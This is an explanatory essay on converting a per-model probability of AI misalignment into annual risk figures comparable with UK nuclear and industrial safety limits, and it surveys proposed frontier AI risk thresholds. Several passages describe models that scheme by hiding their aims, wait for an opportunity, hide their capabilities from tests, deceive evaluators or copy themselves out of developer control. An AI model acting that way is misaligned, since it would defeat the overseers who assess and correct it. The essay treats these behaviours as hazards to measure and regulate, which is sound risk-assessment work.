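# Converting a one-off probability of AI misalignment into an annual risk that regulators and insurers can compare

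## Why a probability for one model cannot be set against an annual limit as it stands

Regulators of hazardous industries usually state risk as a frequency, such as the number of accidents or deaths per year of operation. Insurers also think in annual terms, since they sell most cover a year at a time. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) more often give a single probability that a particular model is unsafe in a particular way, with no unit of time. Anyone who wants to know whether a new model falls within a regulator's limit, or what it would cost to insure, therefore has to convert that probability into an annual frequency. The calculation is quick, but it relies on an assumption about how accidents happen that fits AI models rather badly, though it suits storage tanks.

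Developers train a large model on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training leaves it with tendencies that they can only partly inspect. A model has a misaligned disposition if it has a lasting tendency to pursue aims that its developers and users would reject. Such a model may also scheme, which means hiding its aims from the people who oversee it. According to *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), researchers had by then observed scheming in controlled tests where they gave the model a misaligned goal, and had preliminary evidence of it where they gave it none. Experts disagree about the risk from AI that pursues its own goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts over several rounds, some thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", and others found it implausible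 with current architectures.

### A belief about one model, a count of events

"There is a 1% chance that this model is misaligned" expresses a credence, which is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a particular claim is true. The model is either misaligned or not, and the 1% reflects uncertainty about which, given the evidence. An annual frequency, by contrast, is the expected number of events of a stated kind per year.

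Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that two centuries of disagreement over the meaning of probability came largely from using one word for two ideas. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, even imagined ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. Their example of a frequency is how often the turbine at a particular power plant trips, or shuts itself down, measured as the average number of trips per year if the plant could run for millions of years. To give probability a scale, they pictured a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is your confidence that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower, and you can apply the same figure to a horse race that happens once.

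On this view, a credence in a one-off claim is legitimate. Where data are short, Kaplan and Garrick wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". But people who compare technical risks tend to expect an objective probability. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the major variants of technological risk analysis all interpret probability as an objective frequency or propensity, and not merely as a degree of belief.

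Engineers make a related distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) explains that more data can improve an estimate of aleatory variation but does not remove the variation. No inspection of a fair die, for example, will reveal the next throw. The 1% credence is entirely epistemic, because a perfect method of inspecting the model would change it to 0% or 100%.

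### Why the rate formula works for a storage tank

The usual bridge between a frequency and a probability starts from the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the rate stays constant. Cut a period into many short slices. The chance of getting through one slice safely is 1 minus the rate times the length of the slice. If what happens in one slice has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through them all is the product of those terms, and as the slices shrink the product approaches exp(−rate × time). The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

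P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering statistics handbook, calls this the simplest model of how long things last. It recommends the model for the long middle stretch of a component's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in.

*Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017) gives failure rates for large tanks of flammable liquid. Inspectors at the UK Health and Safety Executive use it when they advise on building near hazardous sites. The rates are 2.5 minor releases per thousand vessel-years and 5 catastrophic failures per million vessel-years, where a vessel-year is one tank in service for one year. Over 20 years, the expected number of minor releases from a single tank is 0.05, and the formula gives a 4.9% chance of at least one. A site with 40 tanks that operates for 50 years accumulates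 2,000 vessel-years, and its chance of at least one catastrophic failure is just under 1%.

That 1% would halve if the site closed after 25 years, and nearly double if the site had 40 more tanks. An analyst who has only the 1% and the 2,000 vessel-years can calculate the annual rate from them. This works because each tank faces the hazard again each year, and because one tank's failure has little bearing on whether its neighbour fails. The rates come from historical data on tanks of this type, though the same document lets specialists use their judgement to adjust the generic values for an unusual site.

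Misalignment has no comparable record. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected real incidents that looked like scheming and found that the more severe harms, including database deletions and an infrastructure outage, were hard to attribute to scheming. Poor interpretation of instructions might explain them as well or better. Even an accurate count of scheming incidents would not be a reliable guide to future risk, because the severity of the harm depends on what people entrust to AI agents, and that keeps growing.

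### Training settles the disposition once

More data might eventually become available, but a deeper difference would remain, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assessor puts the probability that a new model is misaligned at 1%. Suppose also that a misaligned model would have a 10% chance, over a two-year deployment, of causing an event that kills 1,000 people and costs $100 billion. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.1%, or one in a thousand. This is the per-deployment probability, the chance that deploying one model leads to a stated harm at any time while it is in service. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real model.

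Training settles whether the model has the disposition before anyone deploys it. All copies run on the same weights (the numbers that training sets and that govern the model's behaviour), so either every copy has the disposition or none does, and this does not change from year to year unless the developer changes the weights. The years of service are therefore not separate draws, because a single draw, made in training, fixes the result for all of them.

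Software engineers met this problem well before anyone worried about scheming. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, asked how checks on an aircraft's code could ever support a claim about the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Their answer was that the checks support a credence, *p*, that the code contains no serious fault at all. If it does contain one, let *q* be the chance that it fails on any one flight. The chance of surviving *n* flights is then

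*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks with every flight, but the first does not depend on *n*, so the chance of survival never drops below *p*, however long the fleet flies. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory of why certification works and proposed experiments to test it.

The same formula applies to the invented model if *p* is 99%, *q* is 10% and each two-year period in service replaces a flight. The table compares the result with what would happen if the 0.1% risk arose anew every two years, as the risk of a tank failure does. The comparison assumes that the danger from a misaligned model stays constant over time, which may not be true of a real model.

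| Years in service | Chance of the event if training settles the disposition once | Chance of the event if a 0.1% risk recurs every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.41% | 0.50% |
| 20 | 0.65% | 1.00% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 4.88% |

The last row covers a century, far longer than any model will serve, to show that the middle column can never pass 1% while the right-hand column approaches certainty. The columns agree over the planned two years, but the difference still matters because no model that could exist in the example has a risk of one in a thousand. The model has either no risk of this kind or a risk of one in ten, and the assessor does not know which. Kaplan and Garrick's method of drawing a probability curve over possible frequencies shows this. The curve for the tanks would be a hump around the recorded rate, while the curve for the model would be two spikes, a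 tall one at zero and a short one far to the right, with the average in the empty space between them.

Time in service without the event also has to be interpreted differently. If two years pass without it, the credence in misalignment falls only from 1% to about 0.9%, because a misaligned model would not have caused the event in nine cases out of ten. Even that small reduction may be too large. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined the case of a nuclear plant's protection software that had passed its tests without a failure. They found that treating the tests as independent can make the assessment "extremely optimistic", since software can be very likely to pass a long run of tests and still have an undesirably high chance of failing when needed. A scheming model that waits for an opportunity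 would be an example of this.

### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this contrast as one between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from a transition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of state risk, since one of a given size is more likely to strike the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. It suggests AI as perhaps the clearest step risk.

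Bostrom (2026) returns to this contrast in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to heart surgery. An untreated patient runs a small risk every day, while the operation concentrates a much larger risk in an afternoon. Bostrom compares the two risks by converting both into expected years of life. His simplest model assumes 40 remaining years if nobody launches and about 1,400 after a successful launch, so launching increases life expectancy if the chance of immediate universal death is below 97%. Even readers who reject those inputs, as many will, can accept that a one-off probability and an annual hazard need a common unit before anyone can compare them.

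An ordinary commercial deployment combines step and state risks. The 1% is a step risk, because the developer exposes the public to any misalignment when it releases the model, and the length of service does not change the chance that the model is misaligned. The 10% behaves like a state risk, but only for a misaligned model, since each further month gives such a model more tasks and more opportunities to cause harm. Plain mistakes by a sound model look more like tank failures, because they can recur from one task to the next. A worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides an allowance of 1 in 20,000 for harm without human malice equally between mistakes and scheming, although longer service would affect the two halves differently.

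Bostrom's terms fit model releases only loosely, for two reasons. First, a release may be gradual, with trials, wider access and updates, and any update that retrains the model is a further step. Bostrom himself allows that a launch need not have a single moment. Second, the risk can keep rising after a release. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains why the risk from the first superintelligence would probably stop rising once it arrived: either the catastrophe would have happened, or the new system could prevent all later ones. Neither applies to a developer's spring release. If it turns out well, the developer will release another model in the autumn, with its own disposition.

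### What 0.1% leaves out

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that much of the risk from the most capable AI systems could stem from a small number of "go/no-go decisions", such as whether to release a model. A per-deployment probability suits such decisions, but most limits in other industries use a different denominator. The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists limits per year, per flight-hour, per launch, per lifetime and per demand on a safety device.

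A regulator with an annual limit therefore cannot tell from the 0.1% whether the invented model meets it. The figure does not show how the risk divides between the first year and the second, how firm the 1% is, or how large the harm would be. If the limit covers the whole activity and not one product, the regulator also needs to know how many such models will enter service in a year. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives one expected death per deployment, the same result as for a model certain to kill exactly one person. Kaplan and Garrick objected to this kind of multiplication because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely minor harm, and a regulator may well treat 1,000 deaths in one event differently from 1,000 separate deaths.

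For an insurer, multiplying the probability by the loss gives an expected loss of $100 million per deployment, which is not yet a premium. To price a one-year policy, the insurer needs to know the chance that the $100 billion loss falls within that year, and how far a first year without a loss should lower the price of the second. It also needs to account for policyholders claiming at the same time. Forty tank owners will rarely all have a failure in the same year, but forty firms running copies of one model could all claim together if the model has a bad disposition, because every copy shares it.

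## What annual safety limits require and what they assume

British regulators have published both their annual limits and much of the reasoning behind them, so Britain is a useful example of what a converted AI risk would have to satisfy. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, introduced its Tolerability of Risk framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other hazardous work in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites, translates the framework into numbers that its inspectors use when judging a safety case, the operator's written argument that a site is safe.

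### Three regions of risk

The framework sorts risks into three regions by how willing society is to live with them for the benefits they bring. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors, describes unacceptable risks as those too high even for people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing and mining. Broadly acceptable risks are similar in size to the everyday risks of crossing a road or taking a train. Tolerable risks lie between the two.

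HSE defined the boundaries by one person's chance of dying from the hazard in a year. For a member of the public, a risk above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For a worker, the upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 and the lower one is also 1 in a million.

British law requires an operator to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even when they are already tolerable. This means reducing them until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The duty applies in all three regions, and ONR treats it as separate from them. An operator may have done everything reasonably practicable and still run an unacceptable risk, or may run a broadly acceptable risk without having shown that it could not easily do better.

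ONR calls the upper boundary the basic safety level and the lower one the basic safety objective. Under ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), a new facility should at least meet the basic safety level. An older facility that fails to meet it may keep running only if the operator can show that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term. Inspectors should then press for a longer-term plan and consider whether to shut the facility down. Two of the basic safety levels are also legal limits on radiation doses in normal operation. The rest are guidance for inspectors, so an operator that exceeds one can expect scrutiny and perhaps enforcement, but has not automatically broken the law.

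Limits on individual risk suit hazards that threaten identifiable people, such as those who live beside a plant, but they barely constrain a harm that could fall on anyone. The invented model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. If all of this risk fell within a single year, and the victims were a random thousand of Britain's roughly 70 million residents, each resident's chance of being killed by the event would be about 1 in 70 million. That is far inside the broadly acceptable region, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk would have no objection to the model.

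### Which edition is in force

ONR is rewriting its principles, so anyone who uses its numbers needs to know which edition they come from. The 2014 edition, lightly revised in January 2020, is still in force. ONR consulted on a replacement from 27 July to 18 September 2026. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date of the final version, and it had not appeared by late November.

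The risk framework may take longer than the rest. UK ministers argued in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) that the nuclear industry's reading of the tolerability framework had become too cautious. Their example was ONR's public dose target for nuclear sites of 0.02 millisieverts a year (a millisievert is a unit of radiation dose), when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources. They did not change the framework but promised that an expert panel would define its terms for the nuclear sector by June 2026. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* at the end of September that clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR (2026) plans to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings.

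The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) replaces the basic safety objective with a "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not ask for improvements. It also raises several of the lower boundaries for radiation dose, including the public one from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. The boundaries for the chance of death are the same as in 2014, so the numbers in this section hold under either version, at least until the panel reports. The dispute is still a warning to anyone who would apply these numbers to AI, because they reflect a judgement about how much caution is worth paying for, and a government that wants more power stations can reopen that judgement.

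### Limits on disasters

Regulators set a separate limit on societal risk, the risk of events that kill many people at once. HSE's single criterion, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, is that an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE derived the figure from its study of the industrial sites around Canvey Island.

ONR's criterion covers accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. For all such accidents combined, the basic safety level is 10⁻⁵ per year (1 in 100,000) and the lower boundary is 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million). ONR traces the upper figure to the 1990 Barnes report on the proposed Hinkley Point C power station. HSE drew on that report when it suggested that an accident killing one hundred to several hundred people should not happen more than once in 100,000 years.

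Most of the deaths in ONR's count would be cancers predicted from very low doses to very large populations. The count covers 100 years and includes only people in the UK. ONR also uses the death toll as a stand-in for harms it does not measure directly, such as environmental damage and cleanup costs. A limit for AI that used the same 10⁻⁵ figure but counted only immediate deaths would therefore be looser than ONR's.

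### Drawing the F-N line

An F-N curve can be used to compare an installation with such criteria across accidents of every size. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the annual frequency of events that kill N or more people. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the deaths by ten and each step down divides the frequency by ten.

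To draw the curve for a chemical plant, an analyst lists the possible accidents, with the frequency and death toll of each. For every value of N, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all the accidents that would kill at least N people. The curve can only stay level or fall as N increases. The invented AI model has only one possible accident, so its curve is level up to 1,000 deaths and then drops vertically.

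On the same graph, a regulator can draw a line that marks the highest tolerable frequency at each value of N. HSE supplied one point, and analysts commonly extend it into a straight line with a slope of −1, which falls one step for every step to the right. Along such a line, frequency multiplied by deaths always gives the same result. At HSE's point it is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01, so the equation of the line is

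F = 0.01 / N

For 1,000 deaths this gives 10⁻⁵ per year. The line is at 10⁻⁴ for 100 deaths, ten times ONR's limit, but ONR's limit stays the same for larger accidents, so the two are equal at 1,000 deaths. Both criteria therefore limit the invented event to 1 in 100,000 per year, provided that no other possible accident uses up part of the allowance. If the model's 0.1% risk all fell in one year, it would be 100 times that limit, even though the risk to each resident would be negligible.

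The slope expresses an attitude to disasters. With a slope of −1, an installation whose only possible accident sits exactly on the line has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths per year, whether the accident would kill 50 people or 5,000. Larger accidents have to be rarer, but only in proportion to their size. Dutch authorities long used a steeper line as a reference value for hazardous installations:

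F = 0.001 / N²

The Dutch line has a slope of −2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. Expected deaths along the line fall as accidents get larger, so one disaster with 1,000 deaths counts as much worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The line also starts lower, and at 50 deaths it is already 500 times stricter than HSE's point.

| Deaths (N or more) | HSE's point extended at slope −1, per year | Dutch line at slope −2, per year |
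|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 8.3 billion (everyone alive) | about 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻²³ |

### How far the line can go

The bottom row follows from the equations, but neither government adopted it as policy. On the British line, the tolerable frequency of an event that kills everyone is about once in 800 billion years, or 60 times the age of the universe. Whether that figure is meaningful depends on the reason for the line's slope and on what HSE was considering when it chose the point the line passes through.

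There is a good reason to extend the line at least some way. ONR holds that accidents with larger potential consequences should be rarer, and it applies this principle to radiation doses. Accidents at one facility that give people outside the site a dose of 0.1 to 1 millisievert may happen up to once a year. Each tenfold increase in dose divides the permitted frequency by ten (a slope of −1), down to 10⁻⁴ per year for doses above 1,000 millisieverts. If a limit stops tightening beyond a certain severity, the regulator in effect tolerates the worst disasters as readily as those at the point where it stops. Read literally, ONR's societal limit has this flaw, because an accident that killed the whole population would face the same limit of 10⁻⁵ per year as one that killed 100 people. This matters little in practice because no reactor could cause such an accident.

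HSE's own caution is the first reason against extending its societal criterion very far. HSE meant the criterion for major industrial installations, and warned that it might not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Those are familiar accidents with death tolls not far from the ones HSE had in mind. Extending the criterion from 50 deaths to the death of everyone alive would multiply the toll by more than 100 million.

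Also, no one could demonstrate that a frequency is as low as 10⁻¹² per year. Suppose an analysis has a one in a million chance of having missed a route to disaster that would occur once in 1,000 years. That possibility alone adds 10⁻⁹ per year, which is hundreds of times the limit. Any real analysis of an AI system is far more likely than that to have missed something. In practice, a regulator who adopted the extended limit would prohibit every activity that could conceivably kill everyone, and arguing openly for that prohibition would be more honest.

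Such an argument would have to address two things the line leaves out. The line counts deaths, but human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing and leave nobody to recover, which might justify a slope even steeper than the Dutch one. In the other direction, HSE chose its point for activities with the benefits of an ordinary industrial plant, and someone who expects vastly greater benefits from AI will want to weigh those too. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, for instance, launching superintelligence is worthwhile at any chance of universal death below 97%. The gap between 97% and 10⁻¹² comes mostly from disagreement about how much the activity is worth, which choosing a different slope would not resolve.

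The difficulty is much smaller for the invented model, because its 1,000 deaths are only 20 times HSE's 50, and ONR's limit gives the same figure for 1,000 deaths without any extension. At a million deaths, the line is at best a rough indication of how strict a consistent regulator would be, and it gives no guidance for the death of everyone.

### A risky model released for a few weeks

An operator can lower its annual risk figure by carrying out a dangerous activity for less of the year. Nuclear regulators are familiar with this problem because maintenance may require an operator to disconnect a safety system briefly, and decommissioning may involve breaking into a containment. ONR acknowledges in its 2014 principles that annual averages can be the wrong measure for such periods. Its "time at risk" rule sets out what an operator must show instead.

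Under the 2014 rule, the operator must control the hazards at all times. It needs to show separately for each period of elevated risk that the risk is ALARP, and it should keep each period as short as reasonably practicable. It may not justify the risk solely by its short duration, and it should not rely solely on numerical estimates or on averaging the risk over a longer time. It should take any reasonably practicable step to reduce the risk, even if the danger will soon pass. It also needs a way to reverse the situation if something goes wrong, contingency measures in case that fails, and monitoring of the facility's actual state.

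The 2026 draft keeps the restrictions on short duration and averaging. Under the draft, a safety case should also not focus on changing how often an activity happens just to lower the annualised risk. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of operators who repeatedly extend a supposedly temporary period, but it accepts that the risk during a period of heightened risk, expressed per year, may exceed the usual levels if the operator has properly assessed and justified it. A fixed shutdown date can form part of that justification.

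Suppose the developer of the invented model offers to release it for only four weeks, and a misaligned model would be equally dangerous in every week of service. Four weeks is one twenty-sixth of two years, so the chance that a misaligned model causes the event falls from 10% to about 0.4%. Multiplying this by the 1% credence that the model is misaligned gives about 4 in 100,000. If the developer releases nothing else that year, this is its annual figure, which is four times the limit for 1,000 deaths.

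The developer could now reach the limit without making the model any safer. A release of one week would bring the figure down to 1 in 100,000. Averaging the four-week release over five years would bring it to 0.8 in 100,000, as would holding such a release every five years instead of every year. A regulator who followed ONR's rule would not accept any of these arguments as sufficient, because the danger while the model is running is the same in each case, and later years without a release do not reduce the risk to the people exposed during one.

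The regulator would then ask why the developer needs the release. ONR's examples of justified risk include an unusual operation needed to fix a problem and return to normal, safe running. A limited trial that produces safety evidence obtainable in no other way is somewhat similar, but a four-week commercial preview is not, and renewing it every month would make it the kind of repeated extension that ONR warns about. The regulator would also ask how the developer will monitor the model and how it can reverse the release. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw access within minutes, but it cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen. Exposure would then last longer than four weeks, so a calculation based on four weeks would be wrong from the start.

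The assumption that every week is equally dangerous is also doubtful. A misaligned model might wait for a good opportunity or act at the first one. If it would act either early or not at all, the four weeks could contain nearly the whole 10%, and the risk would be close to the original 1 in 1,000. A shorter release reduces the risk proportionally only if opportunities for harm arrive steadily.

ONR gives slightly more weight to time when a facility is near the end of its life. It may accept that an upgrade is not worth making if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. Even then, ONR expects the risk to stay below the basic safety level. If the risk is intolerable, it expects the operator to stop unless there is no safer alternative. A developer could use this argument to avoid retraining an old model that is due for retirement, but not to keep a model in service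 if its risk is intolerable.

### What the limits take for granted

ONR's rules work because a nuclear site has features that a regulator can largely take for granted. One is that the site has a defined boundary and a licence holder who is responsible for it. ONR applies its societal limit to a whole site and some of its other limits to single facilities. Where a limit covers the whole site, ONR expects operators to add up the contributions from its facilities. To calculate the risk to the public from accidents at one facility, analysts assume a person is at the nearest inhabited place or one kilometre away, whichever is closer, or further away if the dose would be greater there.

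An AI model has no site boundary, and the person most exposed to it could be anyone with an internet connection. A regulator would have to decide whether the limit applies to one model, to all of a developer's models in service or to the whole industry. If it applies to each model or developer, ten developers that each run one model exactly at a limit of 10⁻⁵ per year would all meet it, although together they produce a frequency of about 10⁻⁴ per year. The British criteria have the same weakness in principle, but the regulator must license every nuclear site before it can operate and so can keep track of how many there are.

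The limits also assume that someone can estimate a frequency realistically. HSE based its framework on actual industrial data, so ONR wants operators to compare best estimates with it rather than deliberately pessimistic ones. For a complex plant, analysts make the estimate using probabilistic safety analysis, which combines the failure rates of pumps, valves and safety systems into frequencies for whole accidents. Analysts have nothing comparable for the invented model's 1%.

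Even with good data, ONR treats its numbers as approximate. It tells inspectors not to get drawn into arguments over small refinements that would move an estimate across a target, because such refinements do not make an unsafe plant safe. Inspectors should take a pessimistic view of an estimate that only just meets a target. If an accident could be especially severe, or if nobody understands the risk well, ONR may concentrate on the hazard (what could go wrong and how badly) and give less weight to the estimated frequency. Both conditions hold for a model that might be misaligned. A regulator following this advice would spend less time on the 1% and more on what the model can do and which systems it can reach.

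Reactor accidents also have a largest plausible size. A site contains a known quantity of radioactive material, and analysts can model how much might escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people live there. These estimates let ONR set one limit for all accidents above 100 deaths and count only deaths in the UK. The harm from a misaligned model depends on what its users connect it to, which can change after the regulator approves the model. The example assumes 1,000 deaths, but a real assessor would have to justify an estimate of the death toll as well as the probability.

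Finally, annual limits suit activities that continue for many years. A person exposed to the upper individual limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for 80 years has a total chance of about 0.8% of dying from the hazard. A nuclear site that stays exactly at 10⁻⁵ per year has a 0.06% chance over 60 years of an accident with 100 or more deaths, and a chance of about 0.1% over a century. The invented model's whole deployment carries no more risk than a century at a site that ONR would regard as tolerable, but it concentrates that risk in two years, and ONR's rule does not let an operator justify such a concentration by averaging alone. The developer will probably also want to release another model afterwards. Comparing total risks would be fairer for an isolated event, and regulators of space launches set their limits per launch for much the same reason.

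## Risk limits proposed for frontier AI and the units they use

Several groups have proposed limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Union and California now expect large developers to set their own. With a limit written for AI, an assessor would not need to borrow one from the nuclear industry. But to be comparable with an annual frequency, the limit has to specify the harm, the highest tolerable likelihood, the period, and whether it applies to one model, one developer or the whole industry. Most of the proposals specify only the harm, or an ability that could lead to it.

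Much of the work on risk limits goes back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define the thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and most chose abilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had published a single authoritative set of thresholds by January 2026.

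### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues started much of the debate over risk limits in June 2024 by distinguishing capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability beyond which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk, for example, includes any model that can automate cyber operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. A risk threshold sets how much harm is tolerable and how likely it may be. In their template, the chance of criminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they leave X and Y open.

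They preferred risk thresholds in principle, because harm is what the public cares about, but thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base release decisions on. They therefore recommended using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer would choose a tolerable level of risk, model how a system could lead to harm, and find the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Capability tests, which are easier to run, would then show when the model needs more safeguards.

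This procedure works only partly for misalignment. Suppose the limit for the invented model is ONR's 1 in 100,000 per year. With a 1% credence that the model is misaligned, the limit allows a misaligned model at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing the event. The developer would look for the abilities and access to outside systems that would raise the chance above 1 in 1,000, and set its capability threshold below them. Capability tests are much less useful for estimating the 1%, because two models with the same abilities can have different dispositions, and a scheming model might hide what it can do. In effect, a capability threshold limits the damage from a misaligned model but takes the credence as given.

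Koessler and colleagues suggested 12 months as a possible period because it matches the business year. But they noted that a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, so a 12-month limit would miss the harm. It would also miss harm from a misaligned model that waited years for an opportunity. Their unit is a company's decision about one system, such as whether to train or release it, and they count harm anywhere in the world. They added that a limit should be lower if it covers a shorter period or fewer kinds of accident, because it then covers a smaller share of the total risk. Two limits with the same number can therefore differ greatly in strictness.

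### Probability times severity per unit of time

The proposal closest to a regulator's annual limit comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that a developer first state its risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. They want developers eventually to express this as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. Until severity is easier to quantify, they would accept the probability of a described scenario. Their example is a cap of 10% per year on the chance that someone damages critical infrastructure with the help of a large language model.

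That example has a harm, a likelihood and a period, but its unit is unclear. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, which suggests that the 10% covers all language models together. A developer could also read it as an allowance for its own model. If ten developers each used the full 10%, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 65%. The 10% is only an illustration, but any real limit would also need to specify whether it applies to all models together or to each developer separately.

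A limit on probability multiplied by deaths, like an F-N line with a slope of −1, treats a disaster as equal to one that is ten times as likely and kills a tenth as many people. The developer could therefore halve the expected deaths from its hypothetical model, currently one per deployment, by halving either the probability or the death toll.

To make the tolerance usable, Campos and colleagues translate it into pairs of measurements. Each pair has a measure of danger, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, and a measure of control, such as how often containment measures succeed. If a model reaches a given danger score before the controls reach the matching level, development stops until they do. Experts would set the pairs by estimating, for example, which tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage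 points. Such estimates are easier to imagine for hacking than for misalignment. The framework provides for evidence that a model is safe even if other safeguards fail, but its numerical examples concern misuse by people.

### Intolerable abilities, and the industry's reservations

At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU also said they would define thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), drafted by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, offers recommendations for them and for developers. It covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination and job losses, and misalignment comes under two of them. Under "model autonomy", a model crosses the threshold if it can copy itself or smuggle itself out of its developer's control. Under "deception", a model crosses the threshold if it can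 substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety.

These thresholds specify neither a likelihood nor a period. The result for the invented model would depend on a test of its ability to deceive, not on the 1% credence that it has a bad disposition. The paper suggests that regulators add likelihoods later. It offers a template for loss of control in which AI speeds up AI research by y% and the likelihood of losing control rises by z%, but it gives no values for y or z.

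Raman and colleagues compensate for the missing estimates by being cautious. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds, set well before severe harm occurs, and would ignore a developer's safeguards when setting some of them, because users can often bypass or remove safeguards. They also hold that no benefit justifies an intolerable risk, although regulators may weigh benefits against lower risks. Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, would allow a higher limit for a more beneficial activity.

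The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is more doubtful about numerical limits. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to effects on society, but calls them "currently challenging to implement". Aviation regulators can set a limit per flight-hour because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little history to draw on, and their models may fail in ways nobody has seen. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise until better estimation methods exist. Koessler and colleagues describe the same difficulties but want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now. The Forum's members would have to comply with any limit, which gives them an interest in the slower course, but the Forum is right about the missing data.

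### Limits on marginal risk

Some limits apply only to marginal risk, the amount by which a model increases a risk above some baseline. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI. For example, criminals already attack hospitals' computers, so a regulator would want to know how many more attacks a new model would cause. The baseline is then the background frequency, which is how often comparable harm occurs each year from other causes. Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal limits for these existing dangers and limits on total risk for dangers that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control. They also want the increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

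A limit on added risk depends on the choice of baseline. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline includes models already on sale, it rises with every release. Suppose a regulator lets each release add up to 1 in 100,000 to the annual frequency of a given disaster, measured against the existing market. If the industry makes 40 releases in a year and each uses its full allowance, the frequency rises by 4 in 10,000, although every developer has complied. The next year's releases start from that higher level unless older models leave service, and developers cannot withdraw models whose weights they have published. Raman and colleagues call this accumulation a "slippery slope", and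 Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total could rise without anyone detecting it.

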